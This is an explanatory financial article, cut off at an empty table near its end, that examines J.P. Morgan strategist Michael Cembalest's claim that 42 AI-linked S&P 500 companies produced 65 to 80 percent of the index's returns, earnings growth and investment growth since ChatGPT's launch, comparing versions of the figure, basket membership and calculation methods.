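# JPMorgan's finding that 42 AI companies account for most of the S&P 500's returns, profit growth and investment growth since ChatGPT

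## What did JPMorgan report?

In *Semiquincententacles*, a June 2026 special edition of the newsletter *Eye on the Market*, Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management wrote that the AI trade "has driven 65%-80% of S&P 500 returns, profits and capital spending" since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large US listed companies, and "the AI trade" is investors' shorthand for buying shares in companies that stand to gain from artificial intelligence. Cembalest based this figure on 42 such companies in the index, ranging from chip designers to electric utilities.

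JPMorgan's finding covers returns, profit growth and investment growth, but people who repeat it often misstate it as a share of profits, revenue and investment. Returns are gains in share prices, while revenue is the money companies take in from sales. No version of Cembalest's statement, including the one from June, gives a share of revenue. The table behind the January version, in Cembalest's *Smothering Heights* (2026), has rows for price return, for earnings growth and for growth in capital spending and research, but none for revenue.

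The bank's own wording may have added to the confusion. The phrase "earnings, profits and capital spending" appears on the cover of *Smothering Heights* and in the bank's web summary, *Eye on the Market Outlook 2026*, but earnings and profits are the same thing. On the first page inside, Cembalest wrote "returns, profits and capital spending". The table matches the inside page, so "earnings" on the cover looks like a slip.

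That table also shows that the percentages are shares of growth since November 2022, not of the total. The difference is large. The ten biggest companies in the S&P 500, a smaller group than Cembalest's 42, earned 34 percent of the index's profits in May 2026, according to *AI is eating the market and Wall Street strategists have bubble brain* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### The index and the four measures

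The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, which is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, so a very large company moves the index far more than a small one. In July 2026 the ten largest companies made up roughly 38 percent of the index's value, according to Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank. If those ten stocks all rose by 10 percent and the rest didn't change, the index would rise by 3.8 percent. If all 500 companies had equal weight, the same ten would make up 2 percent of the index, and the same rise would lift it by only 0.2 percent. In 2015, Cembalest noted, the ten largest stocks made up just 17 percent of the S&P 500's value.

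A made-up example shows how return, revenue, earnings and capital spending differ. Suppose a company that makes bicycle bells has 1 million shares trading at $20 each, so its market value is $20 million. In its first year it sells $10 million worth of bells, which is its revenue. Wages, metal, rent and other costs come to $9 million, leaving earnings, or profit, of $1 million.

In the second year, the company spends $3 million on a machine, up from $1 million on equipment the year before. This is capital spending (capex), which is money spent on something that will last for years. The company has already paid the full $3 million, but because it expects to use the machine for ten years, it deducts only a tenth of the price, $300,000, from each year's profit. Accountants call this yearly deduction depreciation.

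In the second year, sales are $11 million and costs, including depreciation, are $9.5 million, leaving earnings of $1.5 million. Investors are pleased and bid the shares up to $28. Over the year, revenue has grown by 10 percent, earnings have grown by 50 percent, capital spending has tripled, and shareholders have received a 40 percent return. None of these four numbers can be used in place of another. The return depends on what buyers will pay for a share, which depends on what they expect the company to earn in later years. The shares could have fallen on the same sales and profit if investors had expected more.

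Gaps of this size occur in the real index too. In results reported in the summer of 2026, S&P 500 revenue was up 16 percent from a year earlier and earnings were up almost 52 percent, according to *U.S. earnings are exceptional. Stocks are playing catch-up* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026). Without one-time investment gains at two of the largest companies, earnings rose about 32 percent, still twice as much as revenue. When earnings grow that much faster than revenue, readers cannot work out a group's share of revenue growth from its share of earnings growth. Cembalest's figures therefore do not show whether the basket's share of revenue growth is well below 65 percent.

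### A sentence about exuberance

Cembalest wrote the June edition for the 250th anniversary of the US Declaration of Independence. Its theme is US dominance of world financial markets, and it includes sections on the dollar as a reserve currency, foreign demand for US assets, energy and the rule of law. The statement about AI comes at the end of a section on corporate profitability that is mostly favourable to US companies. In that section, Cembalest argued that investors who buy foreign shares because they look cheap overlook how much more profitable US companies are in practically every major sector. US technology companies, for example, earned 15 percent on their assets, compared with 8 to 8.5 percent in Europe, Japan and China.

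But Cembalest also sees "signs of investor exuberance in the AI trade", and he uses the 65 to 80 percent figure to show how much of the market's recent record depends on that trade. His examples concern investors' behaviour rather than the technology. The gap between the main index of semiconductor shares and its average over the previous 200 days had reached a size last seen in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. Hedge funds had raised their exposure to chip and hardware companies. In South Korea, home of two large makers of memory chips, investors were rapidly increasing their borrowing to buy shares.

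Part of that exuberance did not last the summer. On 1 September, Cembalest (2026) reviewed his calls of the past year in *Rear Window* and listed "the bursting of the Korea/semiconductor/memory stock bubble" among the things he had got right.

An earlier issue of *Top Market Takeaways*, a JPMorgan newsletter on Chase's website, cited the basket's share of returns, earnings growth and capital spending as a reason for gratitude and as proof that AI is "more than just hype". Cembalest was more wary of similar numbers. In January he wrote that the AI theme had "smothered the rest of the US equity market", and told readers that in a concentrated market near its highs the right question is what could go wrong. Both readings fit the figures, since the AI companies' large share of profit growth means that they did well and that other companies contributed little.

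### Which part of JPMorgan

The finding comes from Cembalest, chairman of market and investment strategy for the JPMorgan division that manages money for clients, though headlines tend to credit it to the bank as a whole. Several groups at the bank write about markets, and they do not always agree. Cembalest has written *Eye on the Market* since 2005, on subjects from energy to city finances. According to its disclaimer, the contents are his own judgment, which may differ from the views of other parts of the bank, and the material "in no way constitutes J.P. Morgan Research".

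J.P. Morgan Global Research, the bank's research department, issued its own midyear outlook in June 2026, with forecasts for AI spending and borrowing. It is separate from Cembalest's, but the two are easy to confuse because both came out that month under the same brand and cover the same subject. Cembalest treats the research department as an outside source. For example, when he discusses the falling cost of the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, he cites J.P. Morgan Equity Research in a footnote, much as he cites the *Financial Times*.

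### Four versions of the figure

Cembalest's division has published at least four ranges, including the June one. EconoFact's fact-check *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT* traces the earliest of the four to *The Blob*, a September 2025 issue of J.P. Morgan's *Eye on the Market*. The latest is dated 7 October 2026. Mon Guide Finance, a French personal-finance site, reports it in *Wall Street : 42 valeurs d'IA portent les deux tiers* (2026) and attributes it to J.P. Morgan Asset Management.

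| Version | Growth measured since | Share of returns | Share of earnings growth | Share of growth in capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | November 2022 | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| January 2026 | November 2022 | 65–75% | 65–75% | 65–75% (with R&D) |
| June 2026 | November 2022 | 65–80% | 65–80% | 65–80% |
| 7 October 2026 | January 2024 | 67% | 58% | 81% (with R&D) |

The January and June statements give one range for all three measures, so readers cannot tell from the June statement alone which measure was at 65 percent and which was at 80.

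Moneycontrol's *AI boom fuels 75% of S&P 500 gains since ChatGPT launch* lists the September version's returns for each kind of company. Shares in 29 companies that Cembalest classed as direct AI players had risen 181 percent since November 2022. AI-linked makers of capital equipment had gained 138 percent and AI-related utilities 65 percent. The S&P 500 without these companies had gained 25 percent. Earnings at the direct AI companies had grown 124 percent, while growth in the rest of the index was in single digits.

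The versions differ too much to show that the basket's share of earnings growth dropped from 80 percent to 58 percent in a year. The October figures start in January 2024, so they leave out growth in the first 13 months after ChatGPT's launch, including all of 2023. The basket's membership also changed slightly, with the direct AI group going from 29 companies in September 2025 to 28 in January 2026.

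The figures in the spending column also measure different things. Moneycontrol and Chase both report the September figure of 90 percent as a share of growth in capital spending alone. The January table and the October figures combine capital spending with research and development (R&D), which is largely pay for scientists and engineers. Drug makers and many other companies outside the basket spend heavily on R&D, so including it may explain part of the drop from 90 percent to the January range.

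The four versions support a looser statement, that on each date, and from either starting point, roughly 40 companies accounted for well over half of the growth in the index's value, profits and investment. According to Mon Guide Finance, the other 460 or so companies in the October version accounted for a third of the returns, 42 percent of the earnings growth and less than a fifth of the growth in capital spending and research.

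All four versions also predate a fall in the market. The S&P 500 closed at a record of about 7,819 points on 6 October 2026, the day before the date on the latest figures. In mid-November, a sell-off in AI-linked stocks pushed the index into a correction, a drop of at least 10 percent from a recent high, as the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *JPMorgan expects US stocks to rise 14% by the end of 2027* (2026). If the 42 companies accounted for more than 67 percent of the value lost, their share of the index's gain since January 2024 is now smaller than the October figure. Their shares of growth in earnings and capital spending change only when companies report new results.

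## Which 42 companies are counted?

In January 2026 Cembalest named all 42 companies, which he described as "linked to generative AI", the kind of AI that produces text, images and computer code. He sorted them into 28 direct AI companies, eight utilities and six makers of capital equipment. The table below further divides the 28 direct AI companies by what they sell.

| Group | What the companies sell | Members |
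|---|---|---|
| Direct AI: chips | Processors, memory, and software for designing chips | Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, Micron, Intel, Qualcomm, NXP, Cadence Design |
| Direct AI: data centres | Computing power, online services, advertising | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle |
| Direct AI: hardware | Servers and network switches | Dell, HP, Super Micro Computer, Arista |
| Direct AI: business software | Data analysis, office and design tools, consulting | Palantir, Salesforce, ServiceNow, Adobe, IBM |
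| Direct AI: security | Protection against hackers | Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, Fortinet |
| Direct AI: consumer products | Phones, cars, rides | Apple, Tesla, Uber |
| Utilities | Electricity and gas | NRG, Vistra, NextEra, Southern, Constellation, Public Service Enterprise, Entergy, NiSource |
| Capital equipment | Electrical gear, cooling, turbines, construction | Eaton, Trane, Johnson Controls, Quanta, GE Vernova, EMCOR |

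Many of the 42 companies are part of the supply chain for data centres. Developers train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which sit in servers joined by fast network switches. Many of the buildings that house these servers belong to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which investors call hyperscalers because of the size of their operations.

Data centres also need a great deal of electricity, which is why utilities are in the basket. Microsoft, for example, plans to buy power from the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Constellation is restarting, according to Fundstrat's *Tech 2.0* (2025). Among the equipment makers, Eaton supplies systems for managing electricity, Quanta builds connections to the grid and Trane provides cooling, according to Tiger Brokers' *Meet the Nvidias of power*. UBS's *Power and resources theme intact despite peaking AI capex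 growth concerns* reports that Eaton's fourth-quarter orders from data centres rose 200 percent.

The January 2026 list is the best guide to which companies the June 2026 report counted, but Cembalest may have swapped a company or two by then. In the June report he referred to "our basket of 42" without naming the members alongside the figure, and on 1 September he mentioned a "42-stock US AI basket". He had already changed the list between September 2025 and January 2026, when he dropped Digital Realty, which owns data centres, and added GE Vernova and EMCOR, taking the total from 41 to 42.

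### How the companies got on the list

According to a footnote in J.P. Morgan's September 2025 issue, the bank selected the companies using analyses of earnings transcripts by one of its market strategy teams and by Empirical Research, a separate research firm. These transcripts record the calls in which executives discuss their results with investors. They show which companies talk about AI, but not necessarily how much money those companies make from it. S&P Global (2026) instead looks for the specific lines of revenue at each company that AI is likely to increase.

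Cembalest counts all of each company's returns, profit growth and investment growth toward the AI group, even if the company mainly sells other things. Apple earns most of its money from phones, other devices and services such as its app store. Tesla mainly sells cars, and Uber sells rides and deliveries. Adobe mainly sells design and document software, and IBM sells business software, consulting and mainframe computers. All five use AI in their products, and some investors buy Tesla shares because they expect its self-driving cars and robots to succeed. But these companies would have most of their revenue without the AI boom. Apollo (2026), an investment firm, leaves all five out of its group of 26 AI companies.

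The basket would probably still account for most of the S&P 500's returns if the five companies were counted with the rest of the index. By late December 2025, it accounted for 78 percent of the index's price gain since November 2022, so its share would fall below half only if the five had produced more than 28 of those 78 points. Apple and Tesla are large enough to lower the figure by several points, but 28 points is more than a third of the basket's contribution, and the basket also contains Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Broadcom. The margin is smaller for earnings growth, where the basket's share was 66 percent and a loss of 16 points would bring it down to half.

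### Important AI companies outside the basket

Some of the most important companies in AI are missing from the 42 because Cembalest's finding covers only the growth of the S&P 500, an index of US companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that TSMC uses to print tiny circuits on silicon. Cembalest noted in June that eight of the world's ten most valuable companies depend in large part on TSMC's products.

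For a worldwide view, Cembalest uses a different group: the four hyperscalers and four semiconductor companies (Nvidia, AMD, TSMC and ASML). The eight companies' combined market value rose from $3 trillion to $18 trillion in seven years.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI models, were private when Cembalest published the January list, so the index could not include them. They still affect the basket because they are large customers of companies in it. In June, Cembalest attributed around half of the $2 trillion in future revenue that large cloud providers had under contract to the two labs' commitments. Apollo's grouping, which is not limited to the S&P 500, includes both labs, TSMC, and the South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix.

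### Picking companies after the rally

Cembalest published his September 2025 basket almost three years after ChatGPT's launch but measured the basket's growth from that launch. This risks hindsight selection, since a list made after a rally tends to include the stocks that went up.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Ten companies, each worth $10 billion, announce AI projects on the same day. Three years later, two of them are worth $40 billion each and the other eight are still worth $10 billion each. An analyst who now lists "the AI companies" may think only of the two that everyone has heard of, and finds that they produced the whole $60 billion gain. If the analyst had picked two of the ten at random on the first day, those two would on average have produced a fifth of the gain. The share is higher in the first case only because the analyst chose the companies after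 the gains had happened.

Earnings transcripts can add to this problem. Companies have more reason to tell investors about AI when it is raising their sales than when an AI project has failed, so analysts who search transcripts in 2025 will tend to find companies that did well.

Cembalest seems to have added GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines and grid equipment, with hindsight, since its shares had already risen steeply. Fortune (2026) later listed it among six AI winners whose shares had gained more than 100 percent a year over three years. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the return that Cembalest reported for the capital-equipment group rose from 138 percent to 174 percent, and its earnings growth rose from 58 percent to 155 percent. The new members are probably not the only reason, because the earnings growth he reported for the utilities also rose, from 15 percent to 64 percent,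 with the same eight companies. The equipment makers barely affect the main result, since they produced only 1.3 percent of the index's price gain in the January version.

Other evidence suggests that Cembalest did not simply pick the winners. J.P. Morgan's September issue points out that Intel's earnings and market value had fallen since ChatGPT's launch, yet it stayed in the basket. Many of the biggest winners are also missing from the 42, including Vertiv, Seagate, Sandisk, Western Digital and AppLovin, the other five companies on Fortune's list. Together with GE Vernova, they went from a combined value of $90 billion to almost $1 trillion, which was roughly 3.5 percent of the rise in the index's value since July 2023. Including those five would have made the AI share larger.

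Choosing the companies with hindsight doesn't affect whether these 42 produced 78 percent of the gain. But the figure is weak evidence about how AI companies as a class have done, because nobody listed the whole class in 2022. It also doesn't show that an investor in November 2022 could have known which shares to buy.

### Companies that joined the index later

Nine of the 42 companies were not in the S&P 500 when ChatGPT came out. Palo Alto Networks joined in June 2023 and Uber that December. Super Micro, GE Vernova, Vistra and CrowdStrike followed in the first half of 2024, and Palantir and Dell that September. EMCOR joined on 22 September 2025, two days before Cembalest published the version of the basket that left it out.

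Companies usually join the S&P 500 after they have grown, because the selection committee looks for large, profitable companies and a rising share price helps them qualify. Palantir joined in September 2024, so someone who owned an S&P 500 fund got none of its earlier gains. A calculation that tracks the share prices of today's members from November 2022 includes those gains, even though the index never had them.

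The same problem affects the other side of the comparison, because companies outside the basket have also joined the index after doing well, while weaker ones have dropped out. How much this distorts the basket's share depends on which side gained more from the changes. Even small changes in membership can matter. Yardeni QuickTakes, a market newsletter, warned that weekly dips in analysts' earnings forecasts for the index were misleading because some of its members had just changed. The effect on the basket's returns is probably modest, because its largest companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet and Amazon, were in the index throughout.

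### Other lists of AI companies

In October 2025, JPMorgan economists used 30 AI stocks to estimate how much the boom had added to household wealth, as Axios' *JPMorgan* (2025) reported. The bank's equity analysts had picked the stocks. According to Sherwood News, the 30 made up about 44 percent of the S&P 500's value, up from 26 percent in 2022. If every stock in the index had risen at the same rate since 2022, these companies would have produced about 26 percent of the gain.

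The 30-stock basket is not an independent check on Cembalest's. Li lists the names in *JPMorgan Says 30 AI Stocks Added $5 Trillion to U.S. Household Wealth*, an article on a stock-tracking site, and reports that the bank chose the companies most often connected with AI in news coverage and earnings calls. Apart from Constellation, which Cembalest classes as a utility, the 30 stocks are his 29 direct AI companies of September 2025, in the same order. The only possible mismatch is Cembalest's "HP", which could mean HP Inc., a maker of personal computers and printers. Li's list has Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a separate company that sells servers and is more likely to be in an AI basket.

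Jim Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, does his own calculation but credits his classification of companies to Cembalest. His 41 companies include 29 direct AI companies, eight utilities and four equipment makers, the same split as Cembalest's in September 2025. Bianco found that they made up 48.68 percent of the S&P 500's value in October 2026. Earlier in the year, MoneyShow (2026) reported his estimate that they had produced 70 percent of the increase in the index's value since ChatGPT's launch. They had also contributed 7.6 percentage points of the index's 8.9 percent gain in the first five months of 2026.

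A much broader count comes from BestBrokers, a broker-comparison site and a weaker source than the others. Hoffman (2026), in *The $42 Trillion AI Economy*, classed 218 companies as AI-linked, with 62 percent of the index's value in July 2026. The criteria are loose, and the list includes any company for which AI has become important to its business model, its growth prospects or the reasons investors buy its shares. Hoffman reported that the number of companies meeting them had grown from 38 in two years. Hoffman also identified 58 core companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and AI software firms, worth $32.2 trillion, or about 47 percent of the index.

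| List | Companies | Share of index value | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan's AI stocks | 30 | 44% | October 2025 |
| Cembalest's direct AI companies | 28 | 50% | December 2025 |
| BestBrokers, core companies | 58 | 47% | July 2026 |
| BestBrokers, all AI-linked companies | 218 | 62% | July 2026 |
| Bianco's basket | 41 | 49% | October 2026 |

These shares are too imprecise to compare closely. Cembalest's 28 direct AI companies all appear among the bank's 30, if "HP" is Hewlett Packard Enterprise, yet the smaller group has the larger share. Rising prices between October and December may explain part of the gap. The gap may also exist because the index leaves out stock that rarely trades, such as founders' large stakes, while some analysts count all stock.

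Still, on every narrow list, a few dozen companies make up between 44 and 50 percent of the index's value, because all the lists include the same giants. BestBrokers' 160 additional companies add only 15 percentage points. The exact number of companies also matters little, since removing the 14 utilities and equipment makers lowers the basket's share of the price gain in Cembalest's January table only from 78 percent to 76 percent. Bianco's 70 percent also supports the claim that a small group produced well over half of the gain, although his list came from Cembalest.

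MacroBusiness' *AI bubble builds* (2025) reposted a JPMorgan comment that about 30 AI stocks had driven "almost all of the returns" since ChatGPT. That claim is harder to defend, because Cembalest's figure for 29 direct AI companies that same month was 75 percent. The exact count of 42 also makes the line between AI companies and others look firmer than it is. Most of the 218 companies on the BestBrokers list fall into Cembalest's "S&P 500 ex-AI" column, so some of the growth he places outside AI may also come from the AI boom.

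## How is the 65 to 80 percent calculated?

Cembalest published no table with the June figure, but the range fits a table in his January report, which has data up to 22 December 2025. In that table, the 42 companies account for 66 percent of the S&P 500's earnings growth since November 2022, 71 percent of its growth in capital spending and R&D, and 78 percent of its price gain. Rounding the lowest figure down and the highest up to the nearest five gives 65 to 80, but the June range may have come from other numbers.

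| Group | Price return | Earnings growth | Capex and R&D growth | Share of price gain | Share of earnings growth | Share of capex and R&D growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI (28 companies) | 195% | 159% | 72% | 76% | 63% | 70% |
| Utilities (8) | 66% | 64% | 13% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Capital equipment (6) | 174% | 155% | 20% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| The basket (42) | 190% | 153% | 68% | 78% | 66% | 71% |
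| Rest of the index | 26% | 19% | 19% | 22% | 34% | 29% |

The first three columns of numbers show how much each group grew, and the last three show how much of the index's growth came from that group. The 14 utilities and equipment makers add only about 1 to 3 percentage points to the basket's share in each of the last three columns.

### From growth rates to shares of growth

A group's share of growth depends on how fast it grew and how big it was at the start. For example, an index might consist of bakers, who earn $20 billion a year, and brewers, who earn $80 billion. If three years later the bakers earn $50 billion (up 150 percent) and the brewers earn $96 billion (up 20 percent), total earnings have risen by $46 billion. The bakers produced $30 billion of that increase, or 65 percent, although they earn only 34 percent of the new total.

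The general formula is:

share of growth = (w × g) / (w × g + (1 − w) × h)

Here w is the group's share of the total at the start, g is the group's growth and h is the growth of everyone else. For the bakers, w is 0.2, g is 1.5 and h is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.16), or 65 percent.

Cembalest's table gives the share of growth and both growth rates, but not the starting share. Rearranging the formula, with s for the share of growth, gives the missing number:

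w = (s × h) / (s × h + (1 − s) × g)

For earnings, s is 0.66, h is 0.19 and g is 1.53. The top of the fraction is 0.125 and the bottom is 0.125 + 0.520, so w is about 0.19. This means that of every $100 the index's companies earned in November 2022, the basket earned about $19 and the other companies $81. The basket's earnings then grew 153 percent, to $49, and the other companies' earnings grew 19 percent, to $96. That gave the basket 34 percent of the new total of $145.

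The same steps work for the other two rows:

| Measure | Basket's share of growth | Basket's share of the total, November 2022 | Basket's share of the total, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 78% | 33% | 53% |
| Earnings | 66% | 19% | 34% |
| Capex and R&D | 71% | 41% | 49% |

The 42 AI companies account for two thirds of the growth in the S&P 500's earnings, but only about one third of its total earnings. Mistaking their share of growth for their share of the total makes their profits seem about twice as large as they are.

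In the investment row, the basket's share of growth partly reflects its starting size. Companies such as Microsoft and Amazon already spent heavily before ChatGPT, so the basket began with 41 percent of the index's capital spending and R&D. If every company had increased its spending at the same rate, the basket would still have accounted for 41 percent of the growth.

### Checking the derived shares

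The shares in the last two columns are calculated from Cembalest's rounded percentages, because he did not publish the shares themselves. Rounding could shift each share by up to about 1.5 percentage points. The formula assumes that neither group's membership changes during the period, although some of the 42 companies joined the index after it began.

The result for market value agrees well with a figure elsewhere in the January report, where Cembalest put the 28 direct AI companies at 50 percent of the index's value. The formula gives 51 percent for those 28 companies alone, and the utilities and equipment makers add about 2 points.

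Other narrow counts, including Bianco's, are lower. One JPMorgan comment, which MacroBusiness reposted in September 2025, put about 30 AI stocks at 43 percent of the index. The bank's list of 30 stocks rose from 26 to 44 percent of the index between 2022 and October 2025, while the formula gives a rise from 31 to 51 percent for the direct AI companies. Both shares grew by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7, so the sources differ mainly in how large they show the group to be and much less in how fast its share grew.

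This disagreement affects the headline number for returns. The January table implies the index's value rose by about 80 percent. If a group goes from 26 to 44 percent of an index that rises by 80 percent, it accounts for about 67 percent of the gain, compared with 76 percent for the direct AI companies in Cembalest's table. Bianco's estimate from earlier in 2026 is 70 percent. A cautious estimate of the basket's share of returns is therefore between two thirds and just under four fifths.

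Less data is available to check the earnings figure. The ten largest companies in the index earned 34 percent of its profits in May 2026, the same share that the formula gives for all 42 companies five months earlier. The formula's figure may be a little low, or the biggest AI companies' profits may have grown a lot over those five months.

### Does November 2022 flatter the basket?

November 2022 is an obvious starting point because ChatGPT came out on the 30th of that month. It was also a bad time for technology companies, whose shares had fallen steeply that year as interest rates rose. Amazon reported a net loss for 2022, and Meta's profit dropped sharply.

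Growth measured from a low point includes the recovery of earlier losses. If a share falls from $100 to $60 and then climbs back to $100, it has gained 67 percent since the low, but someone who bought it before the fall has gained nothing. J.P. Morgan calculated that the technology sector rose 158 percent between ChatGPT's launch and the autumn of 2025, and part of that rise made up for losses in 2022.

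In *Abandon Ship!*, a May issue of his newsletter, Cembalest (2026) calculated the basket's shares from four starting dates. The table below also includes the January version and the October version, as reported by Mon Guide Finance.

| Start | End | Share of price gain | Share of earnings growth | Share of capex and R&D growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | December 2025 | 78% | 66% | 71% |
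| November 2022 | April 2026 | 76% | 87% | 75% |
| November 2023 | April 2026 | 68% | 105% | 83% |
| January 2024 | October 2026 | 67% | 58% | 81% |
| November 2024 | April 2026 | 81% | 99% | 88% |
| November 2025 | April 2026 | 42% | 193% | 84% |

The low starting point seems to matter somewhat for share prices. In the May calculation, moving the start from November 2022 to November 2023 leaves out the first year of the rebound and lowers the basket's share of the gain from 76 to 68 percent. But starting in November 2024, long after the recovery, raises it to 81 percent. The basket's share of investment growth is higher with every later start date than with November 2022. The low starting point therefore cannot be the main reason for the concentration.

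In the last row, unlike the others, the basket's share of the price gain was smaller than its share of the index's value. From November 2025 to April 2026, it produced 42 percent of the gain but made up about half of the index. This means AI shares rose only about two thirds to three quarters as much as other shares over those five months.

Some shares in the earnings column exceed 100 percent because earnings outside the basket fell. For every $100 by which the index's earnings rose after November 2025, the basket's earnings rose by $193 and those of the other companies fell by $93. Over a short period the total change can be small, and dividing by a small number produces a large percentage, so the 193 percent is a poor guide to the size of the AI companies' profits.

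### The earnings share is the least stable

The basket's share of earnings growth since November 2022 rose from 66 percent in December 2025 to 87 percent in April 2026. Part of the increase may come from unusual gains in the first quarter of 2026, when Alphabet and Amazon recorded as profit a rise in the value of their stakes in Anthropic, a private company. With about 300 companies having reported, Cembalest put the index's first-quarter earnings growth at 26 percent, or about 16 percent without those gains. The gains therefore accounted for more than a third of the quarter's growth, and both companies that recorded them are in the basket.

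Even so, gains of this kind are too small to explain a jump from 66 to 87 percent. In the example with $100 of earnings in November 2022, the companies outside the basket had added about $15 by December 2025. If that $15 were only 13 percent of all growth by April, the basket would have added about $100. Its earnings would then be about six times their November 2022 level, up from two and a half times in December. There is also little sign that profits elsewhere collapsed, since the median company's earnings per share grew 10 percent in the first quarter.

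The October version is just as hard to reconcile with the one from May. It starts two months later than the November 2023 row, and its shares of returns and investment growth are within two points of that row, but the basket's share of earnings growth is 58 percent instead of 105 percent. Some of the difference may be real, since Cembalest wrote on 1 September that earnings growth had become more broad-based than in 2024 and 2025. But the May figure implies that companies outside the basket had not increased their earnings at all in two and a half years, and five months is a short time for their share of the growth to reach 42 percent.

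A more likely explanation is that the versions use different measures of earnings. "Earnings" can mean profits over the past year, profits in the latest quarter or analysts' forecasts for the next year, and the January and May tables include no definition. Switching from one to another could change the share by many percentage points without any change in the companies.

Cembalest has also summarized the figures inconsistently. In May he recalled the January report as giving a range of 75 to 85 percent, but the range in its text is 65 to 75 percent. The higher range roughly fits the new table he published in May. June's 65 to 80 percent fits the January table better than the newer May one.

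### The drop from 90 to 71 percent

The September 2025 figure seems to have included R&D, as the January figure does, so adding R&D probably does not explain why the basket's share of investment growth fell from 90 percent to 71 percent. Moneycontrol first describes the 90 percent as a share of capital spending growth, but later in the same article as a share of growth in capital spending and R&D together. It also reports that this combined spending had grown 63 percent at the direct AI companies. The January table shows 72 percent, which is close enough to suggest that both versions measured the same thing three months apart.

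The 90 percent is also hard to reconcile with the January numbers. According to the formula, the direct AI companies began with about 38 percent of the index's capital spending and R&D. If their spending grew 63 percent and accounted for 90 percent of the index's total growth, spending at the other companies grew only about 4 percent after November 2022. The January figure for growth at those other companies was 19 percent.

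Earnings growth outside the basket made a similar jump, from single digits in September to 19 percent in January, while the price return rose only from 25 to 26 percent. Only one round of quarterly results came out between the two dates. Cembalest therefore probably changed the data or method he uses for company accounts, which would affect earnings and investment but not share prices. In the May table, which also starts in November 2022, the basket's share of investment growth is 75 percent, much closer to January's 71 percent than to September's 90 percent.

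The versions support the claims about returns and investment better than the claim about earnings. The later tables use similar starting dates and agree closely on returns and investment. For earnings, the safest conclusion is that the basket produced more than half of the growth, since the lowest published figure is 58 percent.

### Would the index have trailed other countries?

In January, Cembalest wrote that without the 42 AI stocks the S&P 500 "would have underperformed Europe, Japan and China". His table compares the rest of the index with three indices from MSCI, which compiles stock indices for many countries. The last column below, calculated from the first two, shows the change in how much investors paid for each dollar of earnings.

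| Group, since November 2022 | Price return | Earnings growth | Capex and R&D growth | Change in price per dollar of earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basket | 190% | 153% | 68% | +15% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | 26% | 19% | 19% | +6% |
| Europe | 33% | 4% | 28% | +28% |
| Japan | 59% | 52% | 37% | +5% |
| China | 50% | 15% | 27% | +30% |

The claim is true of share prices, which rose 26 percent in the rest of the index and more in all three foreign markets, but not of profits. Earnings in the rest of the index grew 19 percent, compared with 4 percent in Europe, 15 percent in China and 52 percent in Japan.

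European shares rose by a third while profits hardly grew, because investors came to pay 28 percent more for the same earnings. China's price gain also came mostly from higher valuations, and Chinese shares were near a low in late 2022, shortly before the government abandoned its strict Covid controls. So the share prices of the 458 or so other US companies fell behind those in Europe and China because of valuations rather than weaker business performance. These US companies fell behind Japan on both prices and profits, and increased their investment more slowly than companies in all three markets.

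The comparison is also uneven, because it removes AI companies from the US index but leaves them in the foreign ones. The European index includes ASML, Europe's largest technology company. In June, Cembalest noted that three AI-related stocks, TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, had strongly influenced the recent performance of emerging markets. A fairer comparison would remove AI companies from every index.

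Such a test could change the result for Europe, whose lead over the rest of the S&P 500 was only 7 points, or less than 2 percent a year. Japan's lead of 33 points is much less likely to disappear. The table counts only price changes. Including dividends would probably widen Europe's lead, because European companies tend to pay out more of their profits as dividends than US companies do.

### How much of the growth did AI cause?

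The basket's share of growth is a matter of arithmetic. It shows which companies the growth came from, but not why they grew.

Counting only the 42 companies' growth beyond that of the rest of the index gets a little closer to AI's effect. If the 42 had grown only as fast as the rest, the index's value would have risen by 26 percent instead of about 80 percent, so their extra growth accounts for 67 percent of the gain. The same calculation gives 58 percent for earnings and 51 percent for capital spending and R&D. These figures are lower than the ones in Cembalest's table because they leave out the growth the 42 would have had by keeping pace with the rest.

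| Measure | Actual growth of the index | Growth if the basket had matched the rest | Part due to the basket's faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value | 80% | 26% | 67% |
| Earnings | 45% | 19% | 58% |
| Capex and R&D | 39% | 19% | 51% |

Treated as an estimate of what AI caused, the result of this calculation is still too high, because some of the 42 companies would probably have outgrown the average without AI. Large technology companies had been gaining ground for years before ChatGPT, and their profits were due for some recovery after 2022.

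The calculation may also credit AI with too little growth, because some of the growth outside the basket came from AI. On 1 September, Cembalest said he believed there was "a powerful trickle-down effect" from the hyperscalers' spending to other sectors. If AI spending raised profits across the index, the rest of the index would have grown by less than 19 percent without AI. The table doesn't show which of the two errors is larger.

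The same problem affects the idea of an S&P 500 without its AI stocks. The calculation can leave out the 42 companies, but if they had never existed, the people who bought their shares would have put that money elsewhere, and some of it would probably have gone into other US companies and raised their share prices. Those companies would also have lost any sales they made to the 42, which would have lowered their profits.

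Cembalest's wording has become more causal. In January he wrote that the returns, profits and capital spending "have been derived from" the 42 companies, as the table shows. In June he wrote that the AI trade "has driven" them, which the table alone cannot establish.

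## Where do the companies' profits come from?

The basket's profits come from four sources: sales of chips and other equipment to data-centre builders, rental of computing power, older businesses such as advertising and retail, and gains on shares in AI labs. Together, the latest results of Nvidia, Alphabet and Amazon include all four. The table below shows operating profit (revenue minus the costs of running the business), except in the last row, which shows the change in the value of Alphabet's investments.

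| Source | Business | Latest quarter | A year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
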